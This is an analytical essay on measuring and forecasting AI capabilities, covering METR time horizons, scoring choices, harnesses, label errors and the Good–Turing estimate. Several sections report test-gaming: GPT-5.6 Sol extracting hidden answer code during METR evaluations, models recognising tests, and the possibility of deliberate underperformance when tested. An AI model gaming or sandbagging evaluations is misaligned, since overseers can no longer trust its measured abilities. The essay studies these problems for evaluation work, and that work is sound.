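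Even with enough tasks, equal steps on a scale may not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models improved at a steady rate, their horizons would grow quickly from 3 to 30 minutes and then more slowly, and a forecaster could mistake the speed-up and the slowdown for changes in the rate of AI progress.

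Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR extended its tests in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Open-ended tasks cover more of a researcher's work, but a computer can't simply check the answers, so the results depend more on who scores them.

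### Scoring rules that change the answer

Scoring can matter even when a computer checks the answers. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

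METR's standard method counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a wide 95% confidence interval (13 to 11,400 hours) because few results remained for the longest tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

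None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure could understate its ability. Counting the attempt as a success could overstate it, since finding a bug in a test is different from doing the work. For a threshold about hacking, however, breaking into the test's hidden files might be relevant evidence.

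METR considered none of the figures robust. It still judged that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. Evaluators can therefore judge whether a model has reached a threshold even when a measurement fails, if they have other evidence. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

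All-or-nothing scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, after researchers reported that several abilities appeared abruptly as models grew. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and its chance of success at each step is q. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the task is q²⁰.

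| Accuracy at each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Between the first row and the fourth, accuracy at each step rises by 15 percentage points, but success on the whole task becomes about 31 times as likely. A small test makes the change look even sharper. With only 20 tasks, a model that is 80% accurate at each step has a 79% chance of completing none, so the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly in a later model.

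When Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of increasing size on arithmetic, scores jumped if an answer had to be entirely correct, but rose smoothly if each answer got credit for how close it was. With a larger set of questions, they found that even the smaller models got some answers entirely right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported sudden abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

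A forecaster can therefore do better by measuring accuracy at each step and calculating the chance of completing the whole task. Small errors in step accuracy still grow in the calculation. If the forecaster predicts 95% accuracy per step but the true figure could be from 94% to 96%, the chance of completing all 20 steps could be from 29% to 44%. The calculation also assumes that the model can't correct its mistakes, which is less realistic for newer models.

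Some jumps remain under a smoother measure, as Zhao and colleagues showed with clusters that persisted when they measured loss. A sharp rise can also matter in practice even if smooth progress caused it. If a cyberattack needs all 20 steps to succeed, the network's defenders face a rapid increase in danger, though measuring success on each step would give them some warning.

### The same model in a different harness

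A harness is the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. The choice of harness is part of elicitation and can greatly change a score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context during a long task.

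Astra would have scored below an 80% threshold with one harness and well above it with the other. The foundation treats the standard result as the like-for-like figure, which makes sense for comparing models from different companies. For a threshold about dangerous abilities, the higher figure is usually more relevant, because an attacker would use the best harness available. If a forecast doesn't specify the harness, the quantity being forecast is undefined.

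A change of harness can also distort a trend. Suppose an older model scored 20% with a weak harness and a newer one scored 55% with a strong harness. If the older model would have scored 45% with the strong harness, then 25 of the 35 percentage points came from the change of harness and 10 from the new model.

Better elicitation can move a model across a threshold after its developer has finished training and testing it. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power when it answers.

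METR tries to limit these problems by using a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness before running the main test. It also checks whether the model reached its token limit, since that may make it fail a task it could have finished. These checks can reveal that testers did too little to draw out the model's abilities, but they can't show that testers did enough, because a model that fails a task may still be able to do it if someone finds the right way to get it to.

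### Wrong answers and uncertain labels

Errors in test questions can lower or raise scores. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The update *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Combining scores from before and after the update would mix results from two different tests.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and the official answers to 20 of them are wrong. A model that solves 90% of the problems correctly would score about 72%, and the most a perfect model could score is 80%. As models approached that limit, their progress would seem to stop. Correcting the answers would raise the first model's score by about 18 points without any change to the model.

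Time horizons depend on another kind of label, the time each task takes a person. METR estimates that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When there is no usable human time, a researcher guesses the length, and about 80% of these guesses fall within a factor of four. METR has likely overestimated many of the tasks labelled as longest, just as the highest scores in a noisy exam are likely to include some lucky ones. A rough correction for this would lower the newest models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

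Other errors work in the opposite direction. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler is a pseudonymous blogger who used AI to write almost all the code, so the result needs checking. If it holds, forecasters can trust the slope of METR's trend more than any single model's place on it. The date when models cross a threshold set at a fixed number of hours depends on both, so a reliable slope alone helps little in forecasting it.

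Mistakes in analysis can have the same effect as mistakes in the questions. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in how it fitted its curves. The correction lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less, so the error had also slightly exaggerated recent progress.

### Abilities that outsiders can't see

A measurement may exist without being public, or the model may be one that outsiders can't test at all. METR spent 11 weeks investigating AI research at Anthropic and published its report on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that all three were better than any model available to the public. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems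 help build better AI systems.)

Including unreleased models changes the trend. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could still have made a case for a single jump with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out. The outsiders' error came from lacking data that the company already had, not from chance or a flaw in their method.

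The investigation also concerned a threshold Anthropic has set at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. In November, METR's best estimate was that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. METR's unusual access improved the estimate but did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. Because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

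Public models can go unmeasured too. METR says its published list is not a complete record of the most capable models. Its page, whose update log ends in May 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without time horizons. Each evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, and METR doesn't have the staff to test everything.

A test can also give a faulty measurement if the model recognises it and behaves differently. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. While testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR saw the model reason about its test environment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. METR says that ruling this out would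 require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Measuring the same model again

To find out how much of a forecast's uncertainty comes from measurement, testers can keep the model fixed and change the test. They can add new tasks, put more effort into elicitation, or have someone else score the results. Any change in the estimate beyond sampling error then comes from the measurement.

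METR did part of this in its March re-analysis. About 15% of its tasks were public, so models might have seen them during training. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a group of five AI research tasks. On one of these, the previous Claude Opus model had failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon estimate.

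METR also tried other curve shapes, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 35%. It concluded that the choice of tasks created more uncertainty than the choice of analysis. This suggests that METR would learn more by adding new long tasks than by refining its formula.

The following invented example applies the test to a threshold. A company must add safeguards if a model can complete 60% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and it measures the same model four times:

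| Measurement | Score |
|---|---|
| Original test with 100 tasks | 48% |
| 300 new tasks of the same kind | 50% |
| Original tasks with a better harness and more computing power | 67% |
| Original attempts, scored by a second team | 46% |

With 100 tasks, the standard error is about 5 points, so the new tasks and the second scorers made no clear difference. Extra elicitation raised the model's score by 19 points, which put it above the threshold. The company should treat the threshold as crossed and test whether more elicitation would raise the score further. If every result had been between 45% and 50%, the company would have had less reason to suspect its measurements and could have looked for errors elsewhere in the forecast.

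To investigate a jump in scores, testers should give the models on both sides of it the same tests, with the same harness and scorer. If the jump disappears, a difference in measurement caused it. If it remains, the cause may be a real change in ability or a fault that all the tests share. For example, a model that deliberately underperforms whenever it recognises a test could score equally badly on all of them. Agreement between tests is therefore more convincing when they work in different ways.

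### Tests that remain impractical

Some measurements are possible but too slow to inform a decision. To label a task that takes a month, someone has to spend a month doing it. If three people attempted each of 20 such tasks, the human work alone would take 60 person-months. By the time they finished, developers might have released several new models.

A threshold that requires a model to succeed almost every time is also much harder to test than one that requires it to succeed half the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 independent trials with no failures.

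Comparisons with people become harder as people come to rely on AI. METR had been running randomised trials to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, who had to do some of their work without it. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) called this method unreliable because some developers had refused to take part or had withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up. The true speedup was probably larger than the measured one.

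Testers can also measure performance on a benchmark accurately and still learn little about the ability that a threshold describes. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success, and METR found that AI did worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. The dispute remains open because Naam's data include little or nothing from Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up. More records of real work from several companies would help resolve it.

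Some thresholds are too dangerous to test directly. Testers cannot responsibly ask novices to make a working biological weapon with a model's help, or let a model attack a real power grid. They instead use harmless laboratory tasks, written questions and simulated networks. These can show that a model has some of the necessary skills, but it is uncertain how well they predict the dangerous ability itself, and more tasks of the same kind would not remove that uncertainty.

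## Allowing for capabilities nobody has asked about

Even a perfect test measures only the ability it was designed to measure. A model may have other abilities that no forecast or test covers.

### Outcomes missing from the list

An analyst forecasting which dangerous ability an AI company will report next might give cyberattacks 60%, biological weapons 30% and automated AI research 10%, which leaves zero for everything else. Bayes' rule can't correct the omission, because it multiplies the earlier probability of each outcome by how well that outcome fits the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero.

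More data on the named abilities may not help either. After another 1,000 cyberattack tests, the analyst might raise 60% to 70%, but the other 30% would still go to biological weapons and AI research. In Young's two-region example, the forecaster also could learn nothing about one region from unlimited data on the other, but knew that the second region existed and could ask for an observation from it. Nobody knows what observation to ask for when the question itself hasn't been posed.

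Forecasters can give a probability to an outcome that somebody has already named, even if they think the training run depends on luck, could learn the result only by carrying out the run, or are waiting for a better test.

Capabilities nobody has asked about don't undermine every forecast. The question "Will OpenAI announce another model at its Critical cybersecurity level by June?" has only two possible answers, yes and no, so no outcome is left out. The danger comes when people treat a list of capabilities as complete, for example when a company tests a model for three dangerous abilities and concludes that it has no others.

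### Abilities that stay hidden until someone tries them

Learning to predict text indirectly teaches language models many other skills. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, gives the example of predicting what a character in a story will say next, which requires a model to work out what the character wants and which events the character knows about. Nolfi cites a result in which GPT-4 solved 95% of 40 classic tests of whether someone understands that another person holds a false belief. Such abilities surprised even the models' developers.

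Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic explain in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) why these abilities can go unnoticed. A language model accepts text on any subject, so a whole area of competence may stay unknown until somebody happens to supply an input that calls on it. They think a model's makers and users may be unaware of most of its abilities even after training. Waiting for the finished model therefore doesn't solve the problem.

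Ganguli and colleagues demonstrated this with a task for which developers did not typically use language models: predicting whether a criminal defendant would reoffend. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, including risk scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another offence within two years. They gave language models short descriptions of defendants, in the same form that earlier researchers had used with human volunteers.

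Accuracy rose with the size of the model. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. The model also showed a similar racial bias. When the descriptions included race, its rate of wrongly predicting that a defendant would reoffend was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Ganguli and colleagues oppose using language models to predict reoffending, and chose the task because its potential for harm was obvious.

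An accuracy of 63% is weak, and Ganguli and colleagues warn that the records contain errors and biases. But the experiment is an example of a question nobody had thought to ask. Since accuracy rose with model size, somebody who had thought of the task earlier could have tested smaller models and forecast an improvement without any new theory of training. Not every case would be so easy, because many of the most surprising abilities, they note, appear only in large models.

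### Step-by-step prompting

In 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the questions they gave an existing model from the GPT-3 family, without changing the model's weights. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* reports that the model's score on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

The arithmetic score was already a defined quantity, and measuring it without the extra sentence introduced an error through weak elicitation. But before anyone thought of asking models to write out their reasoning, nobody could have given a probability to how well that would work. The discovery therefore corrected a familiar measurement and also showed the effect of a method nobody had asked about.

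The same sentence also raised scores on other reasoning tests. A forecaster who predicted each test separately would have guessed too low on several at once because of a single factor that none of the predictions included. Failing to ask one question can therefore cause errors in forecasts of abilities that everybody has named.

### One ability or the whole set

Nolfi separates two prediction problems: whether a model of a given size, trained on a given amount of text, will develop a specified ability, and what the full set of abilities is that language models could ever develop. A forecaster could be good at the first and have no idea about the second. For instance, a scaling curve for programming scores doesn't show which other skills are worth measuring.

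Nolfi nevertheless thinks the full set has a limit. People wrote the text that language models learn from, and human minds shaped human language. Human abilities should therefore be enough to understand that text, and a model trained only to predict it should not develop abilities unknown to humans. He contrasts such a model with AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, because a system that learns by trial and error can find solutions that no person has found.

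Nolfi presents this limit as a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. An author can multiply two large primes and write down the product, followed by the primes. A model that has read only the product must factorise it to predict the primes, and factorising is much harder than multiplying.

The hypothesis also covers less of AI than it did in 2023, because developers now use reinforcement learning as well, which is the kind of trial and error that Nolfi excludes. Even where the limit holds, it doesn't provide a list of possible capabilities, since nobody has catalogued every human ability. Nolfi says that the limit would not rule out superhuman performance or harmful behaviour.

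### Uses that nobody can list

A stronger claim is that some possibilities cannot be listed in advance, even in principle. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) argues for this using the example of a screwdriver. A screwdriver has an indefinite number of uses, and they have no natural order as the whole numbers do. The paper concludes that no procedure could list them all.

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) apply the argument to AI. Somebody can use a screwdriver to open a can of paint or wedge a door. What counts as a use depends on the person's goals and what else they can do, and both keep changing. We also can't deduce one use from another. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, and its corners can crack coconuts, but a program that used Bayes' rule to find better paperweights would never discover that the block can crack coconuts. The paper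 concludes that an algorithm can only recombine the categories it starts with, that only living things can find truly new uses, and that algorithms therefore can't achieve general intelligence.

The step from "no natural order" to "no list" is doubtful. A computer could print every possible English text in order of length, and alphabetically within each length. Every use of a screwdriver that anyone could describe in English would eventually appear, among vastly more nonsense. We have no procedure for picking out the real uses. Roli and colleagues might answer that a string of letters isn't a use until somebody with a goal gives it meaning, but a forecaster needs only a description clear enough to check later.

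Their claim about algorithms also looks less secure than it did in 2022. During one of METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code by using the test software in a way its designers had not intended. If the model was recombining methods from its training data, as defenders of the claim could argue, then recombination can produce the kind of surprise that worries forecasters.

In July 2026, two of the same researchers returned to the subject with a new co-author in *Artificial intelligence* (Roli, Succi and Kauffman, 2026). They distinguish an unpredictable outcome from an "unprestatable" one. A process is unprestatable if nobody can predict how the set of possibilities itself will change. Their main example is the evolution of life, and they also find cases in human art. They consider current AI systems "to some extent, unpredictable but not unprestatable".

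They claim that present AI can't produce outcomes that nobody could have listed, and they use this claim to identify what AI can't do. A critic who cites their work to show that AI capabilities can't be forecast even in principle has to explain why they are wrong about current systems.

This still gives a forecaster little practical help. A model that writes an answer of 1,000 tokens, choosing each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible answers. We can describe how to list them, but nobody could ever read the list. The 2026 conclusion also concerns AI systems, and people decide how to use those systems. If people can invent uses that nobody could have listed, then the uses of an AI system might be impossible to list even though its outputs can be listed.

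### Broad categories and a catch-all

A capability threshold can name a harmful result and leave the method open. For example, one of OpenAI's two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity is that a model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. A method that nobody has imagined would still count, so a forecaster can estimate the probability that a model will meet the condition without having asked about the particular attack.

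Broad categories are harder to test than to write down because testers have to choose particular attacks. A model that fails at 100 familiar kinds of attack may succeed at an unfamiliar one. Some harms may also fit no existing category.

For those, the analyst can add a catch-all outcome, "something else". If it gets 5%, and the named abilities keep their proportions, the forecast becomes:

| Next dangerous ability reported | Without a catch-all | With a catch-all |
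|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60% | 57% |
| Biological weapons | 30% | 28.5% |
| Automated AI research | 10% | 9.5% |
| Something else | 0% | 5% |

The analyst should also decide in advance who will judge whether a reported ability belongs in the last row, "something else". Otherwise people could stretch the definition of a cyberattack after the event to make the forecast look better. Naming a judge also lets others score the "something else" probability like any other. An analyst who makes 40 such forecasts at 5% each should expect about two of them to end in "something else".

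A catch-all avoids giving unlisted explanations zero probability, but it is difficult to update. Suppose a company sees strange behaviour in a new model. An investigator gives two known explanations 45% each and leaves 10% for anything else. The behaviour had a 1% chance of occurring under the first explanation and a 2% chance under the second. To apply Bayes' rule, the investigator also needs its chance under "anything else", which nobody can calculate without a description of the explanation. A guess of 10% raises the probability of the catch-all to 43%, while a guess of 1% lowers it to 7%.

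A forecaster can give unnamed outcomes a probability as a group, so the claim that they can't have one is too strong. But that probability may rest on very little evidence, and it doesn't show which safeguard to build.

### Estimating the share of new types

Past discoveries can provide a less arbitrary number. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the types that have appeared only once. If N is the number of findings so far and N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, then

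chance that the next finding is of a new type ≈ N₁/N

Suppose testers have recorded 200 findings of unexpected abilities in a model and sorted them into types. Twelve of the findings belong to types that appear only once. The estimate is that about 6% (12/200) of further findings will be of a new type.

To see why, take one of the 200 findings at random and pretend it hasn't happened yet. Its type would be missing from the other 199 only if the finding was the sole example of that type. This is true of 12 of the 200 findings.

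The algebra gives the same answer. Let pᵢ be the chance that a finding belongs to type i. After N independent findings, the expected chance that the next one is new is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

because type i must be absent N times and then appear. The expected number of types seen exactly once is N Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing this by N gives almost the same sum, with N − 1 in place of N. The testers don't need to know how many types exist or how common any of them is.

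The estimate is rough in a record of this size. If another eight types have appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation for the error is

√(N₁ + 2N₂ − N₁²/N)/N

where N₂ is the number of types seen twice. This comes to √(12 + 16 − 0.72)/200, or 2.6 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 11%.

Even if each finding is unlikely to be a new type, at least one new type can be likely over several findings. If each has a 6% chance of being a new type, the chance of at least one among the next 20 is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or 71%.

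The estimate assumes that testers keep searching in the same way. If the first 200 findings came from typing questions into a chatbot, they are a poor guide to what testers will find after they give the model a web browser and a week to work. The estimate also assumes that the findings are independent. If testers read each other's reports and look for the same thing, types that would have appeared once will appear several times, and the estimate will be too low.

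The estimate also depends on how findings are sorted into types. If a second team used broader types, so that only three findings were the sole examples of their type, the estimate would fall from 6% to 1.5% without any change in the model. The formula doesn't include severity, so the estimate would be the same whether the next new type was solving crossword puzzles or disabling a power grid. It also can't be used to predict when a new type will appear, because it is based on the number of findings rather than on time.

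### Using a model to look for new tasks

A larger search can uncover questions nobody has asked, which forecasters can then treat like any others. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, used AI models to search. One model, the scientist, proposes tasks for a second model, the subject, which can be another copy of the same model. The scientist is given examples of earlier tasks and tries to propose something different. A filter discards proposals too similar to those already in the collection. The subject attempts the remaining tasks, and the system scores the attempts automatically.

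They tried this on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. It produced thousands of distinct tasks, which they grouped into dozens of broader areas of ability and failure. Human judgements of the results largely agreed with the automatic scores.

That is far more variety than a small team could write by hand, but a count of tasks doesn't show how many were new to the developers, let alone dangerous. The scientist may share the subject's blind spots and so fail to propose some tasks, especially if both are the same model. Automatic scoring is least reliable when the task is unfamiliar or the right answer is hard to recognise. A search of this kind might have found that language models could predict reoffending, because the task is easy to describe and historical records contain the answers. It would have more trouble finding an ability that takes weeks to observe.

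A company could combine such a search with the Good–Turing estimate, but only if it kept the proposals that the filter threw away. The filter removes repeats, so almost every task in the final collection looks like the only one of its type. Suppose the scientist makes 5,000 proposals and the filter keeps 1,000. Treating those 1,000 as the whole record would suggest that nearly every future proposal will be new. If only 250 of the full 5,000 had no near match, the estimated chance that the next proposal will be new is 250/5,000, or 5%. This estimate applies only to the same scientist, since a different one might propose other things.

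### Telling an unposed question from a wrong probability

After a surprise, the best evidence is what people wrote down beforehand. Suppose a company discovers that its model can identify anonymous authors from their writing style. Investigators should look for this ability in the company's dated forecasts, test plans and lists of risks:

| What the earlier documents contain | Likely source of the surprise |
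|---|---|
| The ability, with a low probability | A wrong probability, or bad luck |
| The ability, with a weak test or no test | A faulty or missing measurement |
| A broader category, such as "exposes private information" | An unposed instance of a named danger |
| Nothing that covers the ability | An unposed question |

If the company had given the ability a 2% chance, the surprise might be bad luck rather than a forecasting error, since about one in 50 events given that probability should happen. To show that its probabilities were too low, investigators would need to check many of the company's forecasts together.

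It also helps to test older models. If last year's model could identify the authors too, the ability predates the latest training run. Either nobody had tried it or an earlier test had missed it, and the documents should show which. If scores rise smoothly from older models to newer ones, the company could probably have forecast the ability once somebody had named it.

Investigators should also look at the kind of correction the forecast needs. If the company can fix it by changing 2% to 20%, somebody had already posed the question, but if it has to add a new row, nobody at the company had. Outside researchers may have published the same question a year earlier, in which case the company could have found it by reading their work.

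## Dividing one forecast's error among its sources

A real forecast can contain several kinds of error at once. A forecast of when a model's 50% time horizon will first reach 167 hours, about a working month, shows how large each one can be. METR (2026) called this date and the speed of the long-run trend the two most important things for its original time-horizon study to estimate.

In this example, an outsider who has read everything METR has published is forecasting in May 2026. The forecaster wants to name the quarter in which the first public model with a 167-hour horizon will be released, and has to advise a government at the end of 2026. New public test results will keep arriving until then.

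### Counting the doublings

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The reading was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. A horizon of h hours needs log₂(167/h) doublings to reach 167 hours, and from 16 hours that is

log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings

Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait. In January 2026, METR had published three doubling times, each for a different period:

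| Period | Doubling time | Wait for 167 hours | Date, counting from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 301 days | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 443 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 665 days | February 2028 |

These figures are illustrative. Sixteen hours is a lower bound, because METR had too few long tasks to measure the model properly, and all three doubling times predate METR's correction of March 2026. Newer fits differ only slightly. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) used METR's data in October 2026 and found a doubling time of 129 days since 2023. Poleg reports the same figure from METR's results file, and about 188 days for the whole period. These two doubling times would give waits of 437 and 636 days.

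### A year from the trend and a year from the level

If the starting level is 16 hours, the choice of trend moves the wait from 301 to 665 days, a range of 364 days. If the doubling time is 131 days, METR's interval for the starting level moves the wait from 210 to 563 days, a range of 353. The trend and the level therefore each contribute about a year. Combining them gives these waits, in days:

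| Doubling time | Starting from 55 hours | Starting from 16 hours | Starting from 8.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 143 | 301 | 382 |
| 131 days | 210 | 443 | 563 |
| 196.5 days | 315 | 665 | 844 |

Most of the range from the trend comes from the choice of which models to include. For models since 2023, METR gave a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which changes the wait by only half a year. The rest of the range depends on whether the faster progress since 2023 or 2024 will last, and a forecaster can learn more about that as new models appear.

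The choice of tasks also affects the forecast. On METR's older and smaller set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which would make the wait 558 days. Switching to the newer set made the forecast date almost four months earlier without any change to the models. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

The forecast also assumes a constant doubling time. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 131 days, the wait would fall from 443 to 392 days. If each took 10% longer, it would rise to about 500. Over 3.4 doublings, the shape of the trend matters less than its speed, but this changes over longer periods. METR notes that in one well-known model of AI timelines, changing a single parameter for how doublings speed up can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

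Estimates of the starting level also varied widely. Before METR tested Mythos Preview, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a horizon of 16 hours by comparing 19 earlier models' time horizons with their overall scores on other benchmarks. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours by extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.6. Starting from 87 hours, the wait is only 123 days at the middle doubling time.

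METR's reading supports Donahue's estimate over the 87-hour one, which is outside METR's interval, but METR did not trust its own readings above 16 hours. The gap between the two estimates illustrates epistemic uncertainty, because Anthropic had already trained the model and chance in its training could no longer affect the answer.

METR's interval covers uncertainty about its choice of tasks, but not about the curve shapes and task lengths it examined in March 2026. At the middle doubling time, the largest reduction in METR's estimate from using other curves, 35%, would add 81 days to the wait. The rough 30% correction for errors in task lengths would add 67 days, and the 60% reduction that METR could not rule out would add 173 days.

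Errors in the trend and the level are not independent. Of the 31 tasks in METR's set that take people eight hours or more, only five had measured human times. If researchers overestimated the human times for the others, the newest models' estimated horizons are too long, and growth in recent years looks too fast. Both errors would make the forecast too early. A forecaster who assumes they are as likely to cancel as to add up will give a range that is too narrow.

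Ho and colleagues offer another way to estimate the date. They found that a horizon in minutes is roughly

exp(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is a model's capability on their combined scale of benchmarks. A 167-hour horizon corresponds to a capability of 3.74. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was at 2.65, and they estimate that the best models gain 0.55 a year. At that rate the crossing comes in about August 2027, and their 95% interval for the rate of improvement gives dates from March 2027 to January 2028.

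This is close to the June 2027 estimate, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to METR's horizons, so any error in METR's task lengths also affects their estimate. None of the AI models in their data had a horizon anywhere near 167 hours.

### Scatter around the trend

Even if the trend and starting level are right, the forecast could be wrong because individual models land above or below the line. Some of that scatter may come from luck in training. A forecaster can convert the scatter to days by measuring each model's distance from the line in doublings and multiplying by the doubling time. A model whose horizon is 1.4 times the line's value is half a doubling above it, or about 65 days ahead of the trend.

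If the standard deviation of these distances is half a doubling, or 65 days, the forecaster can use that as an upper limit on the effect of chance differences between models. The true effect is probably smaller, because lasting differences between developers and differences in testing also contribute to the scatter.

Changing the test software can also change a model's estimated horizon. METR ran the same models on the same tasks with its old software and a new system. The estimated horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. These changes equal 56 and 35 days of growth at the middle doubling time. The difference in task scores was statistically significant for o3 but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so part of the change may be due to chance.

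Luck in testing usually has a small effect once METR has run each task several times. METR reports that on tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks. The variance in the outcome of a single attempt at a random task is then 0.25. By the law of total variance, two thirds of this comes from which task METR picked and one third from luck on that attempt. METR makes six attempts at each task, and averaging them cuts the variance from luck to a sixth of its size, which is about 8% of the variance in a task's average score.

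Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern when they re-estimated the horizons from METR's data. If every attempt were independent, with the success rate that a standard curve predicts from the task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Repeated attempts therefore provide much less information than the same number of independent attempts would, and a forecaster who treats them as independent will overestimate the precision of the horizon estimate.

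Because variances add, a forecaster can estimate how much scatter is due to luck in training by subtracting the variance from other causes. The total variance is 0.5² = 0.25. If differences in testing and lasting differences between developers each have a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, each accounts for 0.09. That leaves 0.07, or a standard deviation of about 0.26 doublings, which corresponds to 35 days, compared with 65 days for the total scatter.

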